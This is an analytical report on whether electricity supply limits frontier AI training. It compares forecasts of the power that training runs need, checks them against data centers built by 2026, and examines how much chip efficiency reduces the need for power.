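# Electricity supply as a limit on frontier AI training compute

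## The claim that electricity will limit AI training

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, in data centers that now draw as much power as cities. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. At that rate, demand would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, while power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Since about 2024, some AI executives and policy researchers have argued that electricity will limit the training of larger models. Others think the worry is overdone. The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because people use "electricity will limit AI training" to mean several different things.

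### Power, energy and the gigawatt

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts its data well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Ostrovsky puts the total for a recent frontier language model at around 10^26 FLOP. To finish within months, a developer divides the work among hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that each perform trillions of operations a second. Every operation uses a little electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, and cooling equipment uses more electricity to remove it.

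Power is the rate of electricity use, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours or joules. Training strains the supply of power far more than the supply of energy. The final training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about as much energy as it takes to power a town of 4,000 Americans for a year, according to Ostrovsky. That is a trivial amount for a country, but the developer wants it delivered to one site within a few months. With half the power, the same run on the same kind of chip takes twice as long. Without bigger data centers, companies would have to stretch training runs over several years, according to *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* in the magazine Asterisk.

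The chips account for only part of the load. IT power is the capacity needed for the computing hardware, which includes networking and storage as well as the AI chips. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites an estimate of about 1,400 watts of facility power per H100. If the PUE is 1.3, this is about 1,080 watts of IT power, of which the chip takes 700. At that PUE, a "1 GW data center" holds 30 percent more chips if the gigawatt means IT power than if it means facility power.

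A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 kilowatts on average, so a gigawatt would supply about 830,000 households. Seattle's consumption peaks at about 1.7 GW, and New York City's averages roughly 5 GW. GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, reportedly needed 30 MW. Meta expects the first phase of a new data center to reach 1.7 GW by early 2028, nearly sixty times as much. If Meta used all of it for a single training run, the power used for a run would have roughly doubled every year since GPT-4.

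### Three versions of the claim

People who say that power will limit AI may mean that it will be impossible to get enough electricity for the next, larger training run. This is the ceiling claim, and it depends on whether the fuel, land and generating equipment that exist or could exist are enough to power the run. Showing one workable way to supply that power is enough to refute it.

The delay claim is that the power will come, but later than the chips. Testing it means comparing time to power, the time from choosing a site to having electricity for its chips, with the time it takes to get the chips and put up the building. The clearest evidence would be finished chips sitting idle because they lack electricity. The effect on growth also depends on whether the delay recurs. A single six-month delay would set growth back by six months without changing its later rate. If every doubling took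 18 months instead of 12, training compute would grow about sixfold in four years instead of sixteenfold.

The cost claim is that developers can get power on time if they pay more for it. Whether this would limit training depends on electricity's share of the total cost and on how far its price would have to rise before developers trained smaller models.

Companies can often avoid a delay by paying more for power. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power at its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, it rented portable gas-fired generators, which cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant. A report of a company paying a very high price for power may therefore be evidence against a delay, since the company got the electricity.

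### Who holds which version

Aschenbrenner made an early and detailed case for this claim in June 2024. He extrapolated from GPT-4, assuming that training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) would keep growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly tripling. He allowed a round 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, meaning computing capacity equal to one H100. On those assumptions, the largest training cluster needs about 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW, more than a fifth of US electricity production, around 2030. At the nearer scales, he wrote, power had already "become the binding constraint", meaning that its shortage set the pace and more of any other input would not help. He wrote that the country had little spare capacity, long-term contracts tied up much of what existed, and a large new reactor took a decade to build.

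Citing Aschenbrenner for a ceiling leaves out half of his argument, because the same chapter explains how the power could be supplied. He estimated that the Marcellus and Utica shale gas fields around Pennsylvania, which were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day, could run just under 150 GW of generators. New gas for a 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 wells, which forty rigs drilling three wells a month each could finish in ten months. Supplying the generators and turbines would be harder. He estimated that the power plants would cost about $100 billion and that an efficient combined-cycle plant, which recovers waste heat to make more electricity, would take about two years to build. The remaining barriers were in his view self-made: permitting, utility regulation and corporate climate commitments. He concluded that the power constraint "can, must, and will be solved".

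Two of his numbers now look doubtful. He reached 100 GW by holding the power per H100-equivalent fixed, which makes power grow as fast as compute. He expected chip efficiency to improve, but only to a limited extent. Power that doubles every year soon falls far below power that triples, and Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) projects that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW if trends persist. The two-year construction time assumes that a buyer can get a turbine, but by 2025 manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028.

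That last fact comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that has published two papers on the subject. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, Cy McGeady and three co-authors call electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Most of their evidence is about how long it takes to get power. Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, wait up to seven years, and developers care more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price. The authors also write that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough power for the chips they already own. This would be the strongest evidence for a delay, but they do not say how many chips are idle.

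They document the origins of the shortage better. Between 2010 and 2025 the rated output of US power plants rose by 172 GW to 1,318 GW. Much of the new capacity was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. Grid planners count only a plant's accredited capacity, the part of its rated output that they can rely on at peak demand. At PJM, the largest US grid operator, accredited capacity is 84 percent of rated output for coal, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. Applying PJM's percentages to the whole country, McGeady and his co-authors at CSIS find that accredited capacity stagnated and may even have fallen. Epoch AI is more hopeful. It points out that real electricity prices barely moved in twenty years, which suggests that the country built little because demand grew little. Both accounts can be true. Low demand explains why the US stopped expanding its supply, but not how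 fast the industry can start again.

McGeady and his co-authors do not argue that electricity puts a ceiling on AI training either. They point out that US electricity consumption grew by about 800 terawatt-hours between 1982 and 1991, and they consider the engineering "not difficult". Their recommendations include faster permits and federal money for the grid. OpenAI, which would benefit from both, funded the paper.

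The second CSIS paper, Maryam Cope's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, comes closer to describing a ceiling. It proposes, as a rule of thumb rather than a law of physics, that AI capability scales with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole computing system. Cope also quotes ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, which told investors in 2024 that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability" if the industry failed to address cost and power. Her formula weakens the case for a ceiling, because doubling efficiency achieves as much as doubling power, so capability can grow even when the electricity supply is fixed. Cope concludes that power limits how quickly companies can deploy new compute, which is a delay rather than a ceiling. Her proposed measure, tokens (fragments of text) per joule, also suits running finished models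 better than training them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said more plainly that the problem is delay. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the energy problem came down to money. "I think it's time," Zuckerberg replied. He expected companies to run into energy constraints before they ran out of reasons to invest, and said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Many data centers then drew 50 to 100 MW, and a big one perhaps 150 MW. He said a gigawatt site was "only a matter of time", though he did not expect one the following year.

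Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has made several statements about energy, but only the one from April 2026 is clearly the delay claim. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios (2025), in *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, reports that he was complaining about Chinese energy subsidies and new rules under consideration in US states, and that he softened the remark the same day. Epoch AI treats the remark as an example of the argument that America cannot build power, but the complaint about subsidies is about price. In February 2026 he predicted that investment in supply would lower energy costs, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia CEO Says AI Build-Out Will Eventually Lower Energy Costs* (2026). In March, at NVIDIA's annual conference (2026), he said that "a one gigawatt factory will never become two". This was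 about a single site with a fixed supply, and it supported his sales argument that a customer who cannot get more power should buy the chips that produce the most per watt. In April, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Jensen Huang*, he said that no shortage in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years, and that energy policy worried him more because energy projects take a long time.

Epoch AI's December 2025 essay argues that people overrate the problem. It assumes that US AI data centers will need 100 GW by 2030, more than most of the forecasts it considers, and still expects power shortages to add months rather than years to construction times. Gas and solar would supply part of the total, and another part would come from flexible demand, in which data centers agree to draw less power in the few hours when the grid is short. Epoch AI expects developers to pay extra for power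 they can get quickly, because chips cost far more than the power to run them. It largely accepts that power will become more expensive, but rejects the claim that electricity supply will put a ceiling on AI training.

In March 2024, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, described AI projects as heavily limited by a lack of data center capacity (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024). But when Dwarkesh Patel later interviewed Dylan Patel, the paper's first author, one chapter of the recording was titled "Scaling power in the US will not be a problem", and another named ASML as the main constraint by 2030.

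None of these people defends the ceiling claim without qualification. They disagree about the length of the delay, which is up to seven years in CSIS's worst case and a matter of months in Epoch AI's forecast. Part of the gap is due to geography, because the seven-year figure applies to Northern Virginia, where companies want to be near users and the main internet cables. A training cluster does not have to be there.

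### How frontier training differs from other data center growth

Frontier training has favored large, continuous loads in one place, whereas a company can add capacity for answering users' requests in many regions, a little at a time. Patel and colleagues explain that GPUs generally have to sit together on a high-speed network because they constantly exchange results and wait for one another during a training run. Cope compares training to an industrial process that never switches off, with thousands of chips working in step, often for weeks.

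A country may have ample power overall but no single site that can deliver several gigawatts day and night. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, while a frontier training run could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue.

Training can be located wherever power is available, which gives it an advantage over other data center work. Developers of training sites have been looking for regions with shorter waits for power. McGeady and his co-authors cite Louisiana and Mississippi, which they say had no data center capacity before attracting projects of several gigawatts.

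AI development may also be becoming less dependent on one giant training run at one giant site. In 2024, Zuckerberg expected more of what people call training to consist of models generating synthetic data for other models, which resembles answering users. Epoch AI says much model development has already moved away from the single large run in one location. Ostrovsky presents estimates that final training runs make up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, abandoned approaches and models that the companies never release, and much of this work could presumably run at smaller sites.

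### From power to capability

Electricity affects AI capability only through a chain of other quantities. Facility power divided by the PUE gives the IT power, which limits how many chips can run at once. What those chips achieve depends on their energy efficiency, the operations they perform per joule, and on utilization, the share of their peak speed that the run actually reaches. Multiplying by the length of the run gives the training compute:

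training compute = (facility power ÷ PUE) × energy efficiency × utilization × duration

A developer short of power can make up for it at any later step, for instance by using chips that do twice the work per joule or by training for twice as long. Developers also need enough chips, so Epoch AI doubts that China's faster construction of power plants will decide its contest with the United States. China still lags in both the number and the quality of its AI chips, and would do so even with unlimited electricity.

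The link between training compute and capability is even looser. Researchers keep finding methods that reach a given level of capability with less compute, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency. Training compute multiplied by this gain is called effective compute, which can keep growing at a site with a fixed power supply.

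## How much power a frontier training run needs

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the power that a run of a given size needs:

facility power = (training compute × PUE) ÷ (duration × utilization × energy efficiency)

with duration in seconds and energy efficiency as the peak number of operations per joule of IT energy.

Suppose a site draws 140 MW and its PUE is 1.4. The computing hardware then receives 100 MW, or 100 million joules a second. If the hardware can perform at most 10^12 operations per joule, its peak speed is 10^20 operations a second. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for each other. At 35 percent utilization, the hardware performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, which comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A developer planning a 100-day run of that size can reverse these steps to find that it needs about 140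 MW.

Raising utilization from 30 to 40 percent cuts the power needed by a quarter. Most large runs fall within that range, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit. For the PUE at peak load, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives defaults of about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

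A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts for each 700-watt chip. Large clusters draw about 1,500 watts per chip, including the rest of the facility.

The formula can be checked against Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. EPRI puts its training compute at roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s with a peak facility power of about 150 MW, perhaps for around 120 days. In the 16-bit number format that most models of the time used, an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster could have done at most about 10^27 operations in that time. Grok 3's total is 39 percent of this, near the top of the usual range for utilization. The published numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but the check is weak because outsiders often estimate a model's training compute from the same facts about its hardware.

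### What one gigawatt can train

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* provides figures for newer hardware, based on a 10 GW training run spread over many sites. Ten gigawatts would support about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, each a rack of 72 GPUs, with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^22 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 2 × 10^12 operations per joule the facility uses. This figure already accounts for cooling and electrical losses, so it needs no separate adjustment for PUE.

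A 1 GW site would hold a tenth as much hardware, about 370,000 GPUs with a peak speed of 2 × 10^21 operations a second. If a developer ran all of it for 100 days at 30 percent utilization, the training compute would be

2 × 10^21 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

or about ten times that of Grok 4.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The longest training run disclosed for a recent large model, Falcon-180B, lasted 180 days, and at that length the same site would reach 9 × 10^27 FLOP. With 40 percent utilization over 100 days, it would reach 7 × 10^27. If the developer used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, which runs at half the speed on these chips, the total would fall to 2.6 × 10^27. Estimates of how large a run a gigawatt can support are therefore uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, even when the type of chip is known.

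Better chips will increase the amount of training compute a gigawatt can supply. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that companies could probably have campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030 and that these would support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The bottom of that range is twice what a gigawatt of GB200 servers can do in 100 days, because the estimate allowed for later, more efficient hardware.

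### Why power has grown more slowly than compute

The same formula works for rates of growth. If PUE and utilization stay roughly constant, then

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Training compute for frontier models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2018, while the leading AI chips have become about 1.4 times as energy efficient each year. Training runs have lengthened by 26 percent a year among notable models since 2010 and by around 50 percent a year among frontier models since 2018. EPRI divides compute growth of 4 times a year by 1.4 for efficiency and 1.26 for duration, which gives growth in power of 2.27 times a year. Using 50 percent growth in duration instead gives 1.9 times a year.

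The white paper also contains a more direct estimate, based on what developers have disclosed about the hardware behind each model. The power used to train the five largest models at any given time has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year since 2018. For the ten largest models over fifteen years, the factor is 2.1, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.3. The two methods agree about as closely as one could hope, given that they use different sets of models. Estimates for individual models are rougher. EPRI puts the cluster that trained GPT-4 at 22 MW, for example, while another estimate is 30 MW.

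At these rates, training compute grows by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. Longer runs account for a factor of 3 and more efficient chips for a factor of 5. The remaining factor of 60 has to come from more power. Efficiency gains would remove the problem only if they came much faster than they have so far.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW by 2030

EPRI projects that the largest single training runs will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The white paper's projection comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of the three growth rates from a range set for each. In the middle result, power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, and 80 percent of the results lie between 2.2 and 2.9.

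| | Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in duration per year | Resulting growth in power per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 4.0 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 2.3 |
| Forecast with low gains | 4.2 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 2.9 |
| Forecast with high gains | 4.2 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 2.3 |

The low end of the efficiency range assumes that chips keep improving as they have, and the high end adds a switch to 8-bit training. The white paper extends the past trend for compute, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. It argues that the rate has held since 2018 even though methods changed greatly. Algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year over the past decade without slowing the growth of compute. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, need a lot of compute to run, but they also need training that improves with scale.

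The argument is reasonable for the next few years but weaker after that. The cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. xAI's first cluster in Memphis cost an estimated $7 billion, and at that growth rate a leading cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The white paper itself forecasts that growth in compute will eventually slow, almost certainly by the 2030s.

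The forecast is above the historical trend because it assumes that the duration of training runs will grow more slowly than before. Many recent frontier runs lasted close to 100 days: about 90 for Llama 405B, 90 to 100 for GPT-4 and perhaps 120 for Grok 3. If durations kept growing by 26 percent a year, a run would take 400 days in six years. A 2022 analysis cited in the white paper put the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months, because a competitor to a longer run could start later with better chips and methods, finish on the same day and have the better model. Competition pushes developers to stop well short of that limit, and EPRI assumes that durations will grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year. At 15 percent, a run would take about 200 days in 2030.

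A developer that cannot extend its training run needs more chips running at once, and so more power, to do the same work. If runs lengthened by 26 percent a year, they would be 3.2 times as long after five years, compared with twice as long at 15 percent a year. The slower growth would raise the power needed in 2030 by nearly 60 percent for the same training compute.

The main weakness of the method is that developers could also respond by accepting smaller runs. The three growth rates affect one another. If power kept growing at its historical 2.2 times a year while durations grew by 15 percent and efficiency by about 42 percent, training compute would grow 3.6 times a year instead of 4.2. After five years, the largest run would be a little under half as large as it would otherwise have been. The white paper therefore also extrapolates the historical trend in power, which forms the low end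 of its forecast. Efficiency poses a similar problem, since a developer short of power would probably use better chips to train a larger model, leaving its power demand unchanged.

The forecast also depends on its starting point, a trend value of about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five years of growth at 2.2 to 2.9 times a year would raise that to between 4.1 and 16.4 GW, with 9.5 GW at the middle rate of 2.6. Grok 3 had already used 150 MW. Starting from that figure would nearly double every result, but a single run above the trend is a poor base for a forecast.

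These figures describe demand. Epoch AI writes that it did not model supply constraints in detail, and that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. A single run at the high end, 16 GW, would need more than 1 percent of all US generating capacity and more than half the average power used by all US data centers in 2023. The estimate is not evidence that a 16 GW run will take place or that power will prevent one.

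### A similar figure from data on clusters

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues collected data on more than 500 large AI computing clusters from 2019 to 2025. The computing performance of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while Epoch AI, which took part in the work, reports that power requirements and hardware costs doubled every year. If those trends continue, the leading cluster in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. It would perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 2 × 10^12 per joule. GB200 servers reach that efficiency only in the less precise 8-bit format.

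The 9 GW figure is close to the middle of the EPRI forecast, but it is based on data about whole clusters, which avoids having to estimate how long training runs last. Power grows more slowly in this data, at about 1.95 times a year by EPRI's reading, but starts from a higher base. xAI's Colossus cluster had reached 300 MW by May 2025, twice what Grok 3 had used, and doubling that every year gives 9.6 GW after five years. However, some of the clusters in the data served mainly scientific research, and an owner may not use a whole cluster for one model. Epoch AI also contributed to both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

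Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably produce the chips and raise the money. In a passage that PYMNTS quotes in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, they were less sure about power. They noted that no existing industrial facility operates on the scale of 9 GW and suggested that companies might spread training over several locations.

### Checking the forecasts against construction

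By November 2026, enough large sites were operating to compare with these projections. Epoch AI ranks the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, owned by xAI (now SpaceXAI), is second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

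The ranking counts IT power, whereas the forecasts of training runs use facility power. With the default PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others, New Carlisle needs about 1.24 GW of facility power, Colossus 2 about 1.32 GW and Abilene about 1.15 GW. The order of the first two may therefore depend on which kind of power is counted. By those defaults, three sites had passed 1 GW of facility power. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had listed five that would probably do so by July 2026.

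Construction is ahead of the forecast. Extending the EPRI trend line to November 2026 gives a largest training run of roughly 340 to 570 MW, and the biggest sites could supply two to four times as much. Some of the difference arises because months pass between a data center's opening and the release of the first model trained there. Some may be permanent, since companies may build more capacity than one run requires and use the rest for other work. Developers have been able to find power for the runs the trend projected, at least up to about a gigawatt.

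Anthropic's 2025 prediction that frontier training runs would require linked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027 looks much less likely to come true. Reaching 5 GW would take about four sites the size of New Carlisle, all training one model.

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, almost the same as the long-run growth in power for training. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, or 3.3 times a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.4, which matches the yearly improvement in chip efficiency. If runs at the largest sites also grew 26 percent longer each year, their training compute would grow 4.2 times a year, the same rate as since 2018. The data are too uncertain to support such close agreement.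 When Epoch AI varied its estimates at random within their likely errors, the growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

Planned sites do not keep up with the ten-month doubling. The largest in the November ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present capacity, it would reach about 3,500 MW by then. The next largest plans are an expansion of New Carlisle to 1,925 MW, a Stargate site in New Mexico with 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana with 1,632 MW, all due in 2028.

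This does not necessarily mean that power is running short. Epoch AI lists a planned site only when construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely, and its *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. A company could therefore begin a site in early 2027 that sets the record in 2028, so the present list is closer to a minimum for 2028 than to a prediction.

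The slower pace is also consistent with the EPRI forecast. With a PUE of 1.2, Fairwater would need about 2.7 GW of facility power, near the top of the 1.2 to 3.0 GW that the trend line implies for the largest run in mid-2028. Reaching 4 GW at the start of 2030 would then require a site or group of sites one and a half times as large, which seems feasible. Reaching 16 GW would require six times Fairwater's power within about twenty months, and no site under construction is close to that size.

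All these comparisons rest on estimates. Epoch AI infers the power of many sites from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but uses the number and type of chips where it knows them. It reports that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time. For New Carlisle that range is 740 to 1,450 MW, so the site's lead over Colossus 2 is well within the error. Epoch AI's data covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. It looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has found most of the record holders, but it may have missed one, particularly outside the United States.

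A high-ranking site also isn't necessarily used entirely for one model. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Several customers may share a site. The site with the most power also doesn't always have the most computing capacity. New Carlisle leads in power, but in November 2026 Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center by computing capacity.

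### One training run beside all other AI

Even a very large run takes a small share of the power that AI uses. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its power rating, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. Grok 3's 150 MW is half a percent of that total. A run that used every chip at New Carlisle would take about 4 percent.

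The 30 GW figure measures capacity and assumes that every chip sold is running at full power at the same time, so actual consumption is lower. It is three times the 10 GW that EPRI assumed for 2025, half of it in the United States. Chips sold during 2025 explain part of the difference. The older estimates also assumed less overhead, using about 1,500 watts per H100, a little over twice the chip's rating.

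Starting from its base of 10 GW, EPRI projected that AI capacity worldwide would reach 100 to 140 GW by 2030 if spending or chip production kept growing by 40 to 70 percent a year. Using Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of slower spending growth, it projected 60 GW. If the 30 GW estimate is right, the total would exceed 100 GW before the end of 2029 with growth of 40 percent a year.

The larger forecasts for single runs are hard to reconcile with totals like these. The white paper cites an estimate that the training compute of all models together could be about five times that of the largest run in 2030. If all that training happened at the same time and on similar hardware, a largest run of 16 GW would imply 80 GW for training, leaving only 20 GW of a 100 GW total for everything else. With a largest run of 4 GW, training would take 20 GW. Runs do not all overlap, so training would draw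 less power at any one time than these figures suggest, but a run near 16 GW is plausible only if total AI power grows well beyond 100 GW or if one company gets a very large share of it.

AI power is now split about equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI. Figures from individual companies vary widely. OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 was reportedly $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing. Google reported in 2022 that inference took 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning. Facebook reported the same year that inference took 70 percent of its AI power, training 20 percent and experiments 10 percent. The Google and Facebook figures predate the rush to build large language models, and the OpenAI figures are in dollars, which may not match electricity use closely.

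It is hard to say how the split between training and inference will change. Reasoning models and a growing number of users both increase inference. But developers have a reason to keep the two roughly balanced, because more training can produce a model that does the same work with less computing per answer. If training runs stopped growing while usage continued to rise, training's share would presumably shrink.

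A developer short of power could still enlarge its biggest training run by diverting chips from experiments and from serving users. Doing so would slow its research and reduce its revenue, which limits how many chips any company would divert. Small inference clusters spread across many regions would also be of little use to a single training run unless the developer could link them.

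## How far chip efficiency reduces the need for power

Leading AI chips do about 40 percent more operations per joule each year, so a run of a given size needs roughly half as much power on chips released two years later. But frontier runs keep getting bigger, and a developer gets the improvement only by buying the new chips.

### Where the gains come from

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch takes energy proportional to the capacitance it charges or discharges times the square of the voltage. For decades manufacturers reduced both capacitance and voltage. Voltage has nearly stopped falling, but according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), each manufacturing generation still reduces capacitance and therefore the energy per switch.

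Wires are harder to make energy-efficient than transistors, because their capacitance per unit length hardly changes as chips get smaller. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu say that wires probably now use more energy than transistors.

Fetching data from outside the processor takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) cites figures for 7-nanometer chips. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 210 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching 64 bits, or four such numbers, from high-bandwidth memory takes 350,000 femtojoules. Fetching one number therefore takes about 400 times as much energy as a multiplication, so designers try to use each number many times once it has been fetched.

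Matrix multiplication, which dominates the arithmetic in training, suits this approach because each number in one matrix is multiplied by many numbers in the other. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that process four-by-four blocks of numbers at once, and peak speed rose eightfold. Specialized circuits also share control logic among many operations. More overhead could still be removed. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has at least ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need.

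Using fewer bits per number saves energy because there is less data to move and the multiplier is smaller, since its number of logic gates grows with the square of the number of significant digits. In Lemieux and Overton's figures, a 32-bit multiplication takes about six times as much energy as a 16-bit one. Training tolerates the loss of precision because its results depend more on large collections of numbers than on the exact value of any one. DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 both used 8-bit training, and Nvidia reports success with a 4-bit format in which each small block of numbers shares a scale factor to extend the range. Low-precision training typically also keeps a more precise master copy of the model's parameters so that rounding does not erase tiny adjustments.

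Halving the number of bits per value does not quite double the speed of training, because some of the work stays in wider formats. Microsoft's 8-bit training ran 75 percent faster than the same work in 16 bits.

### Real gains and changes of format

The savings from narrower number formats are nearly exhausted. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 16 to 8 bits gives about the same speedup as two years of ordinary progress, and going from 8 to 4 gives another two years' worth.

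The 40 percent rate comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which lists 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule for the H100 and 2.1 × 10^12 for Meta's MTIA chip, both in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI finds a rate of only 26 percent for a wider set of GPUs used in machine learning. Efficiency doubles in about two years at 40 percent and about three years at 26 percent. Epoch AI's chip guide gives a doubling time of 2.7 years for the 40 percent rate, but doubling in 2.7 years requires growth of only about 29 percent a year.

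The energy efficiency of Nvidia's recent chips has improved by less than 40 percent a year. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32 percent a year. The improvement from the H100 to the GB200 looks smaller still when it includes the power used by the rest of the facility. An H100 cluster performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second for every 1,500 watts, or 0.67 × 10^12 per joule. A GB200 site performs about 10^12 per joule in the same format, which is 1.5 times as many after two years.

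Measuring the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 in 16-bit would raise the efficiency gain fourfold, to about six times, but the extra factor of four is useful only to a developer that can train in 4 bits. Chips have improved much less at arithmetic that does not use special formats such as 4-bit. Epoch AI lists the B200 at 6.2 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations per second, slightly below the older H200 at 6.7 × 10^13.

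AMD is aiming for a 20-fold improvement in the efficiency of whole racks by 2030, according to Quartz's *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy*. Over six years, that would be a gain of 65 percent a year, well above any measured rate. The same article quotes Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia's GPUs are typically 20 times as efficient as traditional processors for certain AI workloads. Frontier developers already train on GPUs or similar chips, so this comparison can't be used to estimate future savings.

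### Where the rest of the power goes

Even a much better GPU improves only part of the site. Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 watts for every watt its GPUs draw at full load. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply this by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by another 1.4. Together these come to 2.44 watts of facility power per watt of GPU power. At a site with 1 GW of facility power, the division is:

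| Use | Power (MW) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPUs | 410 | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers | 217 | 22% |
| Switches and other computing equipment | 88 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 286 | 29% |

The estimate relies largely on Nvidia's reference designs for GB200 systems, and real sites differ from these designs. Cooling varies most, since air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

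If a new GPU does the same work with half the energy, but the other computing equipment needs as much energy per operation as before, the site gets only 1.4 times as much computation from its power, rather than twice as much. This assumes that the energy used for cooling falls in proportion to the heat. Even if the GPU used no energy, the site would get only 2.3 times as much computation.

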